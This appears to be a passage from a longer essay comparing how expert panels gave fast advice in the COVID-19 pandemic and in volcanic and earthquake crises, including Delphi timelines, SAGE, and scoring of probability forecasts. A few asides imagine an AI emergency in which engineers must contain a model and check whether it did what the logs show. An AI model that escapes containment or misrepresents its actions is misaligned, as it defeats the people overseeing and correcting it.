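The American College of Rheumatology convened ten rheumatologists and four infectious disease specialists on 26 March 2020. The panel used a modified Delphi process, rating draft statements from 1 to 9 in two anonymous email votes and discussing them in webinars. According to Healio's *ACR* (2020), the College's board approved a draft summary on 11 April, 16 days after the panel convened. The Rheumatologist gives 29 April as the release date of the full guidance.

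The African League Against Rheumatism produced its COVID-19 recommendations in three weeks in June 2020. Akintayo, Bahiri and colleagues (2020) give an unusually detailed timetable in *African League Against Rheumatism (AFLAR) preliminary recommendations*. The League set up a central committee on 8 June, had a list of panel members by 12 June and had draft statements by 17 June. The 25 members voted on 20 June, began a second vote the next day, and approved the final text on 29 June. Most of the time went on recruiting, writing and editing, and very little on voting. The panel also had a head start because rheumatologists on other continents had already published guidelines it could read.

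This panel cut 126 statements to 22 in three steps. The central committee first removed duplicates and off-topic statements. A first vote then left 24 statements, and a second left 22.

In early 2021, Nurek, Rayner and colleagues ran a Delphi among British doctors on long COVID, in which symptoms persist for weeks or months after an infection (*Recommendations for the recognition, diagnosis, and management of long COVID*, 2021). They asked for first-round answers within four days, but the round took nine. They spent another nine days revising the statements. They asked for second-round answers within five days, and that round took six. All 33 doctors who completed the first round also completed the second.

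A British exercise on obstetric emergencies had more participants but also more dropouts. Maternity units needed a safe way to treat a woman with COVID-19 who was bleeding heavily after giving birth, so the organisers filmed a simulated emergency and asked participants how to improve the response. Of the 105 people who took part, 103 made suggestions, but only 71 people voted in the first Delphi round and 57 in the second.

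| Panel | Voters | Votes | Time taken | Agreed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rheumatologists, 2020 (Healio) | 14 | 2 | 16 days from convening to an approved draft | 77 statements, later merged into 25 |
| African rheumatologists, 2020 (Akintayo and colleagues) | 25 | 2 | 21 days from forming the committee to the final text | 22 statements |
| Long COVID doctors, 2021 (Nurek and colleagues) | 33, then 33 | 2 | 24 days from the first questionnaire to the last answer | 35 recommendations |
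| Obstetric emergencies, 2020 | 71, then 57 | 2 | about six weeks, including the collection of ideas | 16 recommendations |
| Italian lung ultrasound specialists, 2021 | 18 | 2 | five months from the main literature search to the last vote | 20 statements |

These times have different starting points. The long COVID figure, for example, leaves out the meetings in which the organisers wrote the first 33 statements. But even the fastest panel took more than two weeks, several times longer than an official with a Friday deadline could wait.

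The Italian panel was the slow one. It completed a systematic review of the research on lung ultrasound in intensive care before it voted (Vetrugno, Mojoli and colleagues, 2021, *Italian Society of Anesthesia, Analgesia, Resuscitation, and Intensive Care expert consensus statement*). The main search ended on 16 January 2021, the votes ran from March to 16 June, and the paper came out in November. The panel agreed on 18 of its 20 statements in the first vote, so the second vote made little difference to the result. On two of the ten questions, the panel's advice was to follow studies of patients who didn't have COVID-19, which a faster panel could probably have agreed on in an afternoon.

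Dropout is most harmful when the people who leave are the ones dealing with the emergency. In the obstetric exercise, 88% of the human factors specialists (who study how people work with equipment and one another) stayed for the second vote, compared with 70% of the maternity staff. The people who left had given similar ratings to those who stayed, so their absence probably didn't change the result much.

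Nurek and colleagues invited eight clinicians who were setting up long COVID services to join their panel, but four were too busy with acute COVID work. Most of the panel came from a Facebook group for doctors, and 29 of the 33 members had experienced long COVID themselves. They knew things that few other doctors knew in early 2021, but people with the same experience are also more likely to make the same errors. Recruiting experts would be similarly difficult in an AI emergency, because the engineers who know the model best would probably be busy containing it.

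### What counted as agreement

Few statements failed to reach consensus. The Italian panel eventually agreed on all 20 of its statements, and the long COVID doctors agreed on all 33 in their first round. *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccination in patients with immune-mediated rheumatic diseases* (Tavares, Melo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Brazilian panel of 24 approved all 19 of its answers after four anonymous rounds. Some of the advice was hard to disagree with. The only statement that the African panel unanimously rated 9 out of 9 was that patients should wash their hands, keep their distance and wear face coverings.

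Loose rules also made consensus easier to reach. For the long COVID doctors, a statement had consensus if at least 90% of them chose "strongly agree", "agree" or "neither agree nor disagree", so it could pass even if nobody agreed with it. In practice most of them did agree, and only two of the first 27 published recommendations would have fallen below 90% if neutral answers hadn't counted. But the threshold did little to help the organisers find bad statements. All 33 statements passed the first round, and the organisers still rewrote 13 and dropped two, one of them because a respiratory specialist strongly opposed it.

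The African panel had a stricter rule, with odd effects. It dropped a statement if the mean rating was below 7, if two or more members disagreed (a rating of 1 to 3), or if one member disagreed and another was uncertain (4 to 6). Two invented votes among the 25 members show what this means:

| Ratings | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 members give 9, two give 3 | 8.5 | dropped |
| 13 members give 8, twelve give 6 | 7.04 | kept |

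Under a rule that lets any two dissenters veto a statement, the panel would drop the statement that 23 members fully supported and keep the one that left almost half of them unconvinced. Such a rule protects a panel against a confident majority, but it can also remove the advice that people most need. None of the 22 final statements covers whether an infected patient should stop taking methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, although the American panel had answered that question in April.

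The African panel removed the ambiguity of a middle rating on the RAND/UCLA scale. Akintayo and colleagues told members to abstain on anything outside their expertise, so a middle rating meant only that the statement had not convinced them. They also urged members to explain any disagreement in the second vote. One of these comments revealed a misreading, so Akintayo and colleagues discarded the vote on that statement.

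In the obstetric exercise, the second vote could only add to the list of agreed recommendations, because the organisers accepted the 12 that passed the first vote and had participants vote again only on the other ten. Before the second vote, they showed each participant their own earlier rating and a chart of how each profession had voted. All ten got higher ratings the second time, and four passed. This looks like the convergence in the laboratory experiments, because the participants had seen how others voted but no new evidence. However, the 14 people who dropped out may also have affected the ratings.

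Agreement on an action can also hide doubt about the facts. The American panel told infected patients to stop methotrexate, sulfasalazine and most other drugs that act on the immune system, but let them continue hydroxychloroquine. The Hospitalist's *General recommendations for adult rheumatic disease management* quotes a panel member, Dr. Mikuls, as saying that the reasoning wasn't "terribly intuitive" from the statements alone. The panel had argued at length about whether the older drugs suppress the immune system at all, and advised stopping them as a precaution without settling whether they were dangerous. A doctor who weighed the harm of stopping treatment differently would have wanted to know about that doubt.

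This kind of advice also goes out of date quickly. *SARS-CoV-2 &amp; rheumatic disease* reports that German rheumatologists based their March 2020 advice almost entirely on expert consensus, but could draw on patient registries, surveys and case series when they updated it in July. The American College of Rheumatology called its guidance a "living document" and had reached a third version, *American College of Rheumatology Guidance for the Management of Rheumatic Disease* (2020), by December. An emergency panel therefore has good reason to put an expiry date on its advice.

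### Steroids and blood-pressure drugs in later trials

Researchers never tested most of these recommendations in a trial, but they did test some of the early drug advice. On 28 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised doctors not to routinely give steroids outside clinical trials for viral pneumonia caused by the new coronavirus. Steroids calm inflammation, but they can also weaken the body's defences against a virus. Studies from earlier outbreaks had not shown a clear benefit, but in most of them doctors had chosen who got steroids and may have given them to the sickest patients, which would make the drugs look worse than they were.

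The RECOVERY trial, in British hospitals, avoided this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random. It compared 2,104 patients who were given dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with 4,321 who received only the usual care. The researchers announced the result on 16 June 2020.

| Patients' condition when they entered the trial | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
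|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Not on oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The WHO's advice was badly wrong for patients on ventilators, since dexamethasone would have saved about one in eight of them. It was also wrong for patients on oxygen, though less so. It was reasonable for patients who didn't need oxygen. Their death rate was higher with dexamethasone, possibly by chance, but the trial gave doctors no reason to use the drug on them. No single recommendation could have been right for all three groups, but the RAND/UCLA method would have had the experts rate steroids separately for each.

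In March 2020, a panel of intensive care specialists gave separate advice on steroids for two groups of ventilated patients. The panel belonged to the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that writes guidelines for critically ill patients. It used GRADE, a system for rating the quality of evidence and then making a strong or weak recommendation. The panel weakly recommended steroids for ventilated patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and weakly recommended against them for those without it. This advice was closer to RECOVERY's result than the WHO's was, though RECOVERY found a benefit for ventilated patients as a whole.

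This one success does not show that GRADE works better than Delphi, because the WHO had not used a Delphi for its January advice, and the success may owe more to the choice of question than to the grading. GRADE's clearer advantage is that it lets a doctor see how weak the evidence is. In the American and African rheumatology guidance, "high" consensus means only that the votes were close together, which can happen even when fourteen specialists have almost no evidence.

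A panel can grade the evidence and also measure agreement among experts. Tavares and colleagues rated the quality of the non-randomised studies they found with the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a checklist, and then ran a Delphi on the advice. Every answer had the support of more than 80% of the panel, but they still warned that high-quality evidence was scarce.

The best part of the WHO's advice may have been its exception for trials. The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patients in March and had a result on dexamethasone about three months later. Britain's coordinated research on treatments grew out of a meeting held by 27 January, according to the Government Office for Science (2024), which supports the government's scientific advisers. If an expert panel can't agree on whether something works, or whether an AI model did what the logs show, it can at least recommend a test that would settle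 the question.

RECOVERY doesn't contradict the rheumatologists' advice on steroids. Their patients were already taking steroids for another disease, and the two panels advised them either to avoid stopping suddenly or to continue at the lowest effective dose. The African panel voted four days after the RECOVERY announcement, but it had excluded COVID-19 treatment from its scope.

The panels' advice on blood-pressure drugs held up better. Early in the pandemic, some doctors feared that ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers helped the virus by increasing the protein it uses to enter cells. The American panel advised patients who needed the drugs to stay on their full dose. The African panel advised against routinely stopping them, with a mean rating of 8.2 out of 9.

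In Brazil, the BRACE CORONA trial then randomly assigned 659 hospital patients with mild or moderate COVID-19 to stop or continue these drugs for 30 days. Those who continued spent an average of 22.9 days alive and out of hospital, and those who stopped spent 21.9. Death rates were 2.8% and 2.7% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial found no reason to stop the drugs. This was a fairly easy success for the panels, because they had only told doctors to continue an established treatment. Two cases are also far too few to show how often such panels are right.

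### Committees that agree by talking

Governments needed advice much faster than the clinical panels could produce it. In Britain it came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no fixed membership and invites experts to suit each crisis. SAGE first met on 22 January 2020 and held 105 meetings over about two years, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic. More than 350 scientists contributed. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the meetings, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, was co-chair.

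SAGE participants discuss the evidence rather than using a Delphi, and the minutes set out a consensus without naming who said what. The Government Office for Science says that Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to the government's emergency committee, where they gave the advice aloud before the written minutes followed. No Delphi in the table was nearly that fast. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell whether the participants agreed before the discussion began.

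The Office argues that critics misunderstood what SAGE meant by consensus. SAGE tried to summarise the state of knowledge, including what was uncertain and why, and didn't require everyone to hold the same view. For example, the minutes of 17 September 2020 recorded high confidence that the epidemic had spread beyond local hotspots, but only moderate confidence that the virus was spreading faster than the latest estimates suggested. Whitty described the aim as giving ministers the mid-point and spread of opinion.

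SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, came closer to a structured procedure. It estimated R, the average number of people each infected person infects. When one estimate differed noticeably from the others, the modellers looked for the reason, and sometimes found that it used different data or assumptions. If the estimate still seemed scientifically sound, they reported the result with less certainty. This resembles the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the subgroup, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people at SAGE were there to challenge one another's evidence, as any scientists would.

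SAGE also separated facts from decisions. In June 2020 it advised that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart, and that this estimate was very uncertain. It did not recommend a distance. Ministers weighed the extra risk against the damage to businesses and reduced the recommended distance to one metre. An AI panel could similarly estimate how much a suspension would reduce the chance of an attack, and leave officials to weigh that against the harm the suspension would cause.

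Expert advice works only if ministers ask for it. In July 2020, ministers announced a discount scheme for restaurants without first telling SAGE or Vallance. In October they introduced three tiers of local restrictions, again without asking SAGE. Vallance and Whitty learned of the plan shortly before it took effect, and Vallance warned that cases would probably rise.

The WHO's Emergency Committee had the narrower task of advising the director-general on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern, the organisation's formal alert at the time. Its members met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. They met again on 30 January and advised declaring an emergency, which the director-general did the same day.

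The experts had good reason to change their minds that week, because confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,000 and the virus began to spread from person to person outside China. A second round on 24 January, with the same evidence, might have produced agreement, but that agreement would have been worth much less. The committee could only answer yes or no, and in its first statement it suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. If the committee had published each member's probability that the outbreak would spread widely abroad, governments would have had something to act on while the members still disagreed.

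### The Inquiry on groupthink

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised Britain's experts for groupthink, but mostly for the period before the pandemic. Its first report, in July 2024, covered the country's preparations. According to The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for ‘radical reform’ in pandemic planning* (2024), the Inquiry found that advisory groups "did not have sufficient freedom and autonomy to express dissenting views", that groupthink often undermined their advice, and that ministers had not challenged it enough. The Inquiry proposed bringing in outside "red teams" to challenge the evidence and plans.

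The second report, in November 2025, was more favourable to SAGE. The Inquiry's summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, praises SAGE's advice as high-quality and produced "at extreme pace". It criticises SAGE for recruiting through existing networks and relying on people who could take time away from their normal jobs, without systematically checking that it had a wide enough range of expertise. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry recommended recruiting experts openly. Hallett also notes that SAGE was designed for short emergencies but had to run for two years.

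The UK Covid-19 Inquiry held all four UK governments responsible for the slow response. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up their actions as often "too little, too late".

The Government Office for Science defended SAGE in January 2024, before either report came out. It said that SAGE did not suppress dissent, that most participants had found the debate robust, and that publishing the minutes and papers let outsiders challenge the advice. It also argued that more detailed minutes would take longer to write and would be no more likely to be read in an emergency. This is a strong argument against recording every opinion, but a one-line range of private estimates would take almost no time to read. The participants' view that the debate was robust is weaker evidence, because a group that settled on an answer too early may also feel that it argued well.

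SAGE's process didn't prevent a serious early mistake. The BBC reports that Vallance admitted the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer, which was the plan until mid-March 2020. The advisers also admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the Inquiry never explained why advisers failed to challenge assumptions that turned out to be false.

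Groupthink may explain SAGE's mistake, but the American modellers who answered their surveys separately also forecast far too few cases that March. If SAGE's mistake came from poor data or shared assumptions, secret voting wouldn't have helped much. SAGE would have needed people with different data or assumptions, whom open recruitment and red teams are supposed to provide.

SAGE could have learned which problem it had by collecting a private estimate from each participant before the discussion. If the estimates had varied widely but the agreed statement did not reflect that range, the discussion was probably hiding disagreement. If nearly all of them had been close together and too low, the error was there before the discussion began.

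## Expert probabilities in volcanic and earthquake crises

Since the 1990s, some volcanologists have collected separate estimates from each expert during emergencies. Their problem is much like that of an AI emergency, because the event they fear may never happen and precautions against it are expensive.

### Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995. It destroyed the main town, and in June 1997 it killed 19 people. About two thirds of the 12,000 inhabitants eventually left. In December 1997 a panel of scientists made the first full risk assessment for the British government, and a Scientific Advisory Committee took over the work in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) explains that the scientists kept the same method throughout because a new one could have changed the estimated risk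 when nothing had changed at the volcano. Officials might then have doubted the estimates.

The committee usually met every six months. Its members used monitoring data, computer models and the behaviour of similar volcanoes to give probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as an explosion or a large collapse of the lava dome. Most forecasts covered the next 12 months. The analysts used Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions, to combine the forecasts, and then simulated the risk of death for people in each part of the island. In a typical result reported in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), the committee gave a 34% chance, with a range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be a return of flowing lava.

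Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of these forecasts with the Brier skill score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The skill score compares it with a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline).

A forecast that scores above zero beats the baseline, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The committee scored above zero on 84 of the 110 forecasts, or 76%. It did so on 61 of the 75 that Aspinall and Wadge call life-critical, which is 81%, although both publications give 83%. It did so on only 23 of the other 35, or 66%, so it did better on the life-critical forecasts.

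This is an unusually long record, but counting positive scores is a weak way to measure accuracy. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline only as "uninformed". If it gave every scenario a 50% chance, its Brier score would always be 0.25, and any forecast that gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance would beat it. The 34% forecast would have a skill score of 0.54 if the lava didn't return and −0.74 if it did. Most dangerous scenarios don't happen in a given year, so someone who called all of them unlikely would also get mostly positive scores. An average skill score would be more useful, because one confident mistake would lower it a lot.

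The 110 forecasts also overlap, because the committee looked a year ahead about every six months. A single quiet year could therefore produce two positive scores for the same scenario. Aspinall and Wadge were also scoring their own committee. In his lecture notes, Aspinall attributes the failures on some life-threatening scenarios to caution, which presumably means that the committee gave high probabilities to events that didn't happen. That is safer than giving low probabilities to events that do happen.

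The committee's regular meetings were so far apart that Montserrat is a better test of accuracy than of speed. The island's volcano observatory gave the day-to-day warnings and recommended changes to the official hazard level. The committee's assessments were valid only until the next significant event, after which it had to update them.

It is hard to say how much the forecasts helped. As of 2015, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several fast-moving flows of hot gas and rock had recently travelled further towards populated areas, and could easily have killed people if officials hadn't updated the access restrictions. But Aspinall and Wadge concede that few, if any, decisions can be traced to a particular piece of the committee's advice. The committee could show how much a larger evacuation zone would reduce the risk, but Montserrat had no agreed level of tolerable risk, so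 officials still had to decide whether the reduction justified more people losing their homes.

### Whakaari, December 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tourists used to visit. It erupted at 2:11 pm on 9 December 2019, killing 22 of the 47 people there. The police led the recovery of the bodies still on the island, and needed to know how likely another eruption was while a team was ashore.

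Volcanologists at GNS Science, New Zealand's geological research institute, had already been estimating the chance of an eruption at Whakaari since early 2013 to decide whether their own staff could safely work there. They review the monitoring data together, then each gives a separate estimate. GNS publishes a range that typically runs from the median of these estimates to the 84th percentile, which reflects the view of the more worried scientists. Christophersen (2017) also describes a separate workshop at which experts estimated probabilities for a computer model of the volcano.

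On 10 December, the day after the Whakaari/White Island eruption, Rotorua Now carried a GNS statement that another eruption affecting the main crater floor was about as likely as not. The scientists made a new estimate every day from 11 to 19 December. On 12 December they started reviewing the data at 10 am, and Deligne (2019) published the result at 1:45 pm in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*. Two days later, the estimate was published 85 minutes after the review began. The fastest clinical panel during COVID-19 took more than two weeks, but it had to agree on dozens of statements, while GNS had only one question to answer.

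The question was also clear. It asked for the chance, within 24 hours, of an eruption that could affect the island beyond the vent area that GNS had marked on a photograph. *Whakaari/White Island eruption* (Rosenberg, 2019) mentions a few short episodes of minor ash emission on 18 December, which didn't count under this definition.

The table gives the daily estimates. The first comes from the Rotorua Daily Post and the third from the broadcaster TVNZ (2019). The rest come from Deligne's updates and other bulletins by GeoNet (2019), the monitoring service that GNS runs.

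| December 2019 | Chance of an eruption within 24 hours | Midpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 40–60% | 50% | Rotorua Daily Post |
| 12 | 50–60% | 55% | Deligne |
| 13 | 50–60%, according to news reports | 55% | TVNZ |
| 14 | 35–50% | 42.5% | Deligne |
| 15 | 30–45% | 37.5% | GeoNet |
| 16 | 30–40% | 35% | Deligne |
| 17 | 25–40% | 32.5% | GeoNet |
| 18 | 20–40% | 30% | Deligne |
| 19 | 15–30% | 22.5% | GeoNet |

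### From a probability to a recovery mission

On 11 December, the director of civil defence said that conditions on the island ruled out a recovery (RNZ, *Scientists say another eruption of Whakaari / White Island is still likely*, 2019). On 13 December, an eight-person military team spent four hours there and retrieved six bodies (Reuters, *Six bodies retrieved from New Zealand volcanic island*, 2019). The published chance of an eruption had not fallen, but by then the police had a detailed plan, the team had protective suits and breathing equipment, and volcanologists were watching live data from a navy ship nearby. The families had also waited two more days, and the local mayor spoke of a "growing sense of desperation". If a panel had voted on 11 December on whether to send a team, its answer would have been out of date two days later, even though its estimate of the chance of an eruption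 would still have been usable.

The team also wasn't going to be there for 24 hours. If the risk is the same in every hour, then

chance in h hours = 1 − (1 − chance in 24 hours)^(h/24).

A daily chance of 50 to 60% becomes 11 to 14% over four hours. Colonel Rian McKinstry of the New Zealand Defence Force told reporters that the military had worked with a 6% chance of an eruption in any three hours, which met its safety requirements. That is equivalent to about 39% a day, and is lower than the 8 to 11% per three hours implied by the published range. The military may have had a newer estimate or one for a narrower kind of eruption. Either way, a three-hour figure was much more useful to it than a daily one. In the water case, if engineers expect a patch in 48 hours, officials deciding whether to suspend the model until then need the chance of an attack in that period as well as the 30-day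 figure.

The danger to each person also depended on how close they were to the crater. Scoop's *GNS Science maps show risk levels at White Island still high* (2019) describes the maps GNS released, which showed the risk of death at different distances. When the estimate fell to 15–30% on 19 December, GNS reduced the distances for its own staff's access zones.

GNS's probabilities were clearer than the words it used with them. It called a 30–45% chance "medium likelihood" on 15 December and a 30–40% chance "unlikely" the next day. On 12 December it lowered the alert level from 3 to 2 because the volcano was no longer erupting, but the chance of another eruption was still 50–60%. In Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019), a GNS volcanologist had to explain that the alert level was not a forecast. The same release described the risk as "unchanged", but another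 GNS scientist, presenting a map dated the same day, said the estimated chance was increasing every day.

Quick estimates also have to reach the right people. *Whakaari/White Island Volcanic Eruption Response* (Hosie, Pettigrew and Bibby, 2020), a later review for the government, condensed observations from 25 agencies into 19 findings. Eight were about unclear roles and responsibilities, and six about the flow of information. A committee that gives responders scientific and technical guidance was working in its first emergency.

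### Nine days without an eruption

Whakaari did not erupt again in those nine days. Deligne's own updates and GeoNet's bulletins give figures for 12 December and for 14 to 18 December. The midpoints for those six days add up to 2.3, so if they were right, eruptions should have happened on about two of the six days on average. If the days were independent, the chance of no eruption at all was

0.45 × 0.575 × 0.625 × 0.65 × 0.675 × 0.70 ≈ 5%.

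The figure for 13 December is less certain. News reports that day gave 50–60%, but this may have been the previous day's estimate. Deligne says the estimate for 14 December was somewhat lower than the one for the 13th, so that day's midpoint was probably between 42.5% and 55% on the 13th. Including the 13th lowers the chance of no eruption to between 2% and 3%. Over all nine days in the table, the midpoints add up to 3.6 and the chance of no eruption is about 0.9%.

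Using midpoints is a little unfair to GNS if the lower end of each range was the group's median. With the lower figures, the chance of no eruption is still only about 10% over the original six days and just over 2% over all nine. By contrast, a steady chance of 10% a day would produce nine quiet days 39% of the time. The estimates were probably too high, but the evidence for this is weaker because the days weren't independent.

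Suppose that in each of a hundred crises, a panel gives a 40% chance of an eruption every day for six days. In half of the crises the volcano erupts on 80% of the days, and in the other half it never erupts. Eruptions happen on 40% of all the days, so the panel is well calibrated overall. But about fifty of the crises pass without any eruption, while multiplying the daily chances of no eruption would give about five. Six days without an eruption in one crisis would then be almost no evidence against the panel.

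However, a panel in that position should lower its estimate after quiet days. If it initially thought the two kinds of crisis were equally likely, one day without an eruption should reduce its estimate from 40% to about 13%. The GNS midpoints took six days to fall from 55% to 30%. If the scientists had already allowed for the earlier quiet days in each morning's estimate, multiplying the chances is reasonable and the 5% is a fair guide to how well they did that week.

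The nine estimates are a poor guide to how the scientists would do in another crisis. Each morning, the same people judged the same volcano with much the same idea of what was happening underground. One wrong assumption could have raised all nine estimates, so together they are little better than a single forecast as evidence of the group's general accuracy.

On 17 December, GeoNet acknowledged that the estimates might seem high, and explained that several processes could cause an eruption, each of them hard to forecast within 24 hours. This is only partly convincing, since not knowing when something will happen doesn't make it likely to happen today. People also sometimes answer 50% when they mean that they don't know. But a second eruption was plausible, because Whakaari had erupted three times in October 2013. Underestimating the risk could also have led to the recovery team's deaths,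 while overestimating it would mainly have delayed them.

On 2 December, a week before the fatal eruption, the same procedure had given an 8–14% chance of an eruption within four weeks, or 0.3–0.5% a day. The group later thought an eruption much more likely during nine days when none happened, so it may have given too much weight to the latest events. But the 2 December estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, because an eruption should follow about one in ten forecasts of 8–14%.

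### Kaikōura, 2016

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck near Kaikōura, on New Zealand's South Island, on 14 November 2016. Afterwards, scientists detected slow slip on the boundary between two tectonic plates under the North Island. In slow slip, a fault moves over days or weeks without shaking that people can feel. This can add stress to nearby stuck sections of the fault, which can break in a large earthquake. The slow slip on the east coast lasted about a week, but further west it was still going on in December. Scientists had been able to detect slow slip there for 15 years and had never seen it in so many places at once.

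GNS had models for forecasting aftershocks, but none included slow slip, so scientists from GNS and Victoria University weighed the evidence themselves and consulted specialists abroad. *What do these slow-slip events mean for future large earthquakes?* (Little, 2016) gave their estimate on 9 December, 25 days after the earthquake. They put the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more in the coming year at about 5%, roughly six times as high as before the Kaikōura earthquake. Little doesn't say when the experts first met, so they may have needed much less than 25 days. Little also doesn't describe any procedure for voting or combining their estimates.

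No earthquake of that size struck the area in the following year, but this hardly tests the estimate. A year without one had a 95% chance under the new estimate of 5% and a 99.2% chance under the earlier estimate of about 0.8%, so the quiet year favours the earlier estimate by a factor of only 1.04. It would take about 70 quiet years to favour the earlier estimate by 20 to 1, but the 5% estimate covered only one year. A large earthquake would have favoured 5% over 0.8% by about six to one. But it would have favoured an estimate of 50% even more, so it couldn't have shown that 5% was right.

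A group with a good record on many earlier forecasts might still do badly on a new kind of question, and Little describes this as probably the world's first attempt to include slow slip in an earthquake forecast. GNS warned that the uncertainty was large but gave no range around the 5%.

The advice issued with the forecast didn't require a very precise probability. GNS told people to prepare for earthquakes and tsunamis, which it said all New Zealanders should do at all times. That advice would have been the same at 0.8%. A government considering something more expensive, such as closing weak buildings for a year, would have needed to know whether the experts' range was closer to 4–6% or 1–20%.

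### Piton de la Fournaise, 2021

*Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a large panel could work remotely during an eruption. In the scenario, lava broke out just above an inhabited town at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion. The local observatory had dealt with 81 eruptions inside the volcano's uninhabited caldera since 1979 but only two outside it, so the panel had very few precedents to draw on, as experts would in an AI emergency.

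The experts had a day of training on 12 April 2021. On 13 April they heard a half-hour talk and spent 45 minutes on 16 seed questions. They then received four bulletins, 20 minutes apart, which covered more than a day of the imagined crisis. With each bulletin they answered three questions, such as how likely an eruption was within six hours or when the lava would reach a certain place, and gave a low, a middle and a high figure for each. The questionnaires took about two hours in total. The analysts processed the answers over the next 18 hours and presented the results on 15 April.

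A trained panel can therefore produce numerical answers within two days, even with 28 people in nine countries. Tadini and colleagues think an online form linked to the software could cut the processing to a few tens of minutes. But they had spent 12 months preparing, mostly writing and revising the questions. The pandemic caused some of this delay, because the organisers didn't know who could take part. Piton de la Fournaise was erupting inside the caldera that week, and three more experts started the exercise but dropped out because of connection problems or real emergencies.

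The weights caused more trouble than the timetable. The standard version of the classical model would have given weight to only two of the 28 experts. The analysts lowered the cutoff so that eight experts received weight, and dropped a seed question on which the answers were widely scattered. Analysts in other studies have made similar choices, but these analysts made theirs after seeing the answers to the seed questions. In a real emergency, an official might reasonably ask whether a different choice would have changed the advice. Tadini and colleagues found that the results would have differed without the two best-scoring experts. On most questions, though, equal weights gave similar results to the classical model, and using them would have avoided arguments about the cutoff and the dropped question.

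One weighted average also hid a serious disagreement. The scientists put the chance of an eruption within six hours at around 90%, while three civil protection officers and a retired journalist put it at around 20%. The median for the whole panel was 41%. Four people are too few to show how civil protection officers think in general, but an official would have wanted to see both sets of answers and the reasons for them.

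The published paper also disagrees with itself about some of the medians.

| Question | Median in the table of results | Median in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption within a week | 43% | 44% |
| Eruption within six hours | 41% | 62% |
| Lava reaches the sea | 68% | 6% |

The 6% must be a mistake, because the discussion gives a range of 28% to 90% around it. The 62% for an eruption within six hours is also suspicious, because the discussion gives 56% for an eruption within a week, and the shorter period can't have the higher probability. Nobody caught these errors in more than a year of writing and editing, so a panel with two days should have someone check the numbers before they go to officials.

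The organisers discouraged discussion so that the experts wouldn't influence one another. Observatory staff said they felt "isolated", because in a real crisis they would have asked the earthquake specialists what the signals meant. Tadini and colleagues recommend allowing such exchanges in a real emergency. If the experts first gave estimates privately, as in the IDEA protocol, a panel could allow discussion and still have their independent answers.

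Discussion might also have exposed one expert's apparent assumption that the eruption would happen in the caldera, where almost all recent eruptions had happened. When the second bulletin placed the tremor beyond the edge of the observatory's usual map, which covered the caldera, this expert asked whether the map was wrong.

A weighted expert estimate can be badly wrong if the question rests on a false premise. Aspinall's lecture describes a workshop on XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. The organisers tested the experts on seed questions and then asked how common the infection was. The weighted answer for the United States was 1 in 279 adults. Researchers later concluded that the virus was a laboratory contaminant and that there was no good evidence that it infected people. In an AI emergency, a panel should estimate how likely the finding is to be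 real before estimating the harm it could do.

The eruption in the La Réunion exercise was imaginary, so the exercise can't show whether the experts' estimates were accurate. It does show that yes-or-no answers would have served officials badly. Most of the experts wanted to be at least 80% certain before saying there would be no eruption by the next day, and their ideas of what "unsure" meant ranged from 0% to 100%. The exercise also led the local civil protection team to begin discussing a full-scale evacuation drill for an eruption outside the caldera.

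### L'Aquila, 2009

For several months in early 2009, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 31 March the Civil Protection Department brought its commission of scientific advisers to the city for a meeting of about an hour. The advisers discussed the tremors but used no structured method, and no one collected a probability from each expert. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, a senior official of the department had told residents there was no danger. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

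A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and reduced the official's sentence.

The GNS scientists also worked quickly, and an hour is enough for a dozen people to write down a probability and explain it, so the length of the meeting wasn't the main problem. A Delphi would not have predicted the earthquake either. Most swarms of small earthquakes end without a large one, so even experts who took the tremors seriously would probably have given a low probability of one in the following week.

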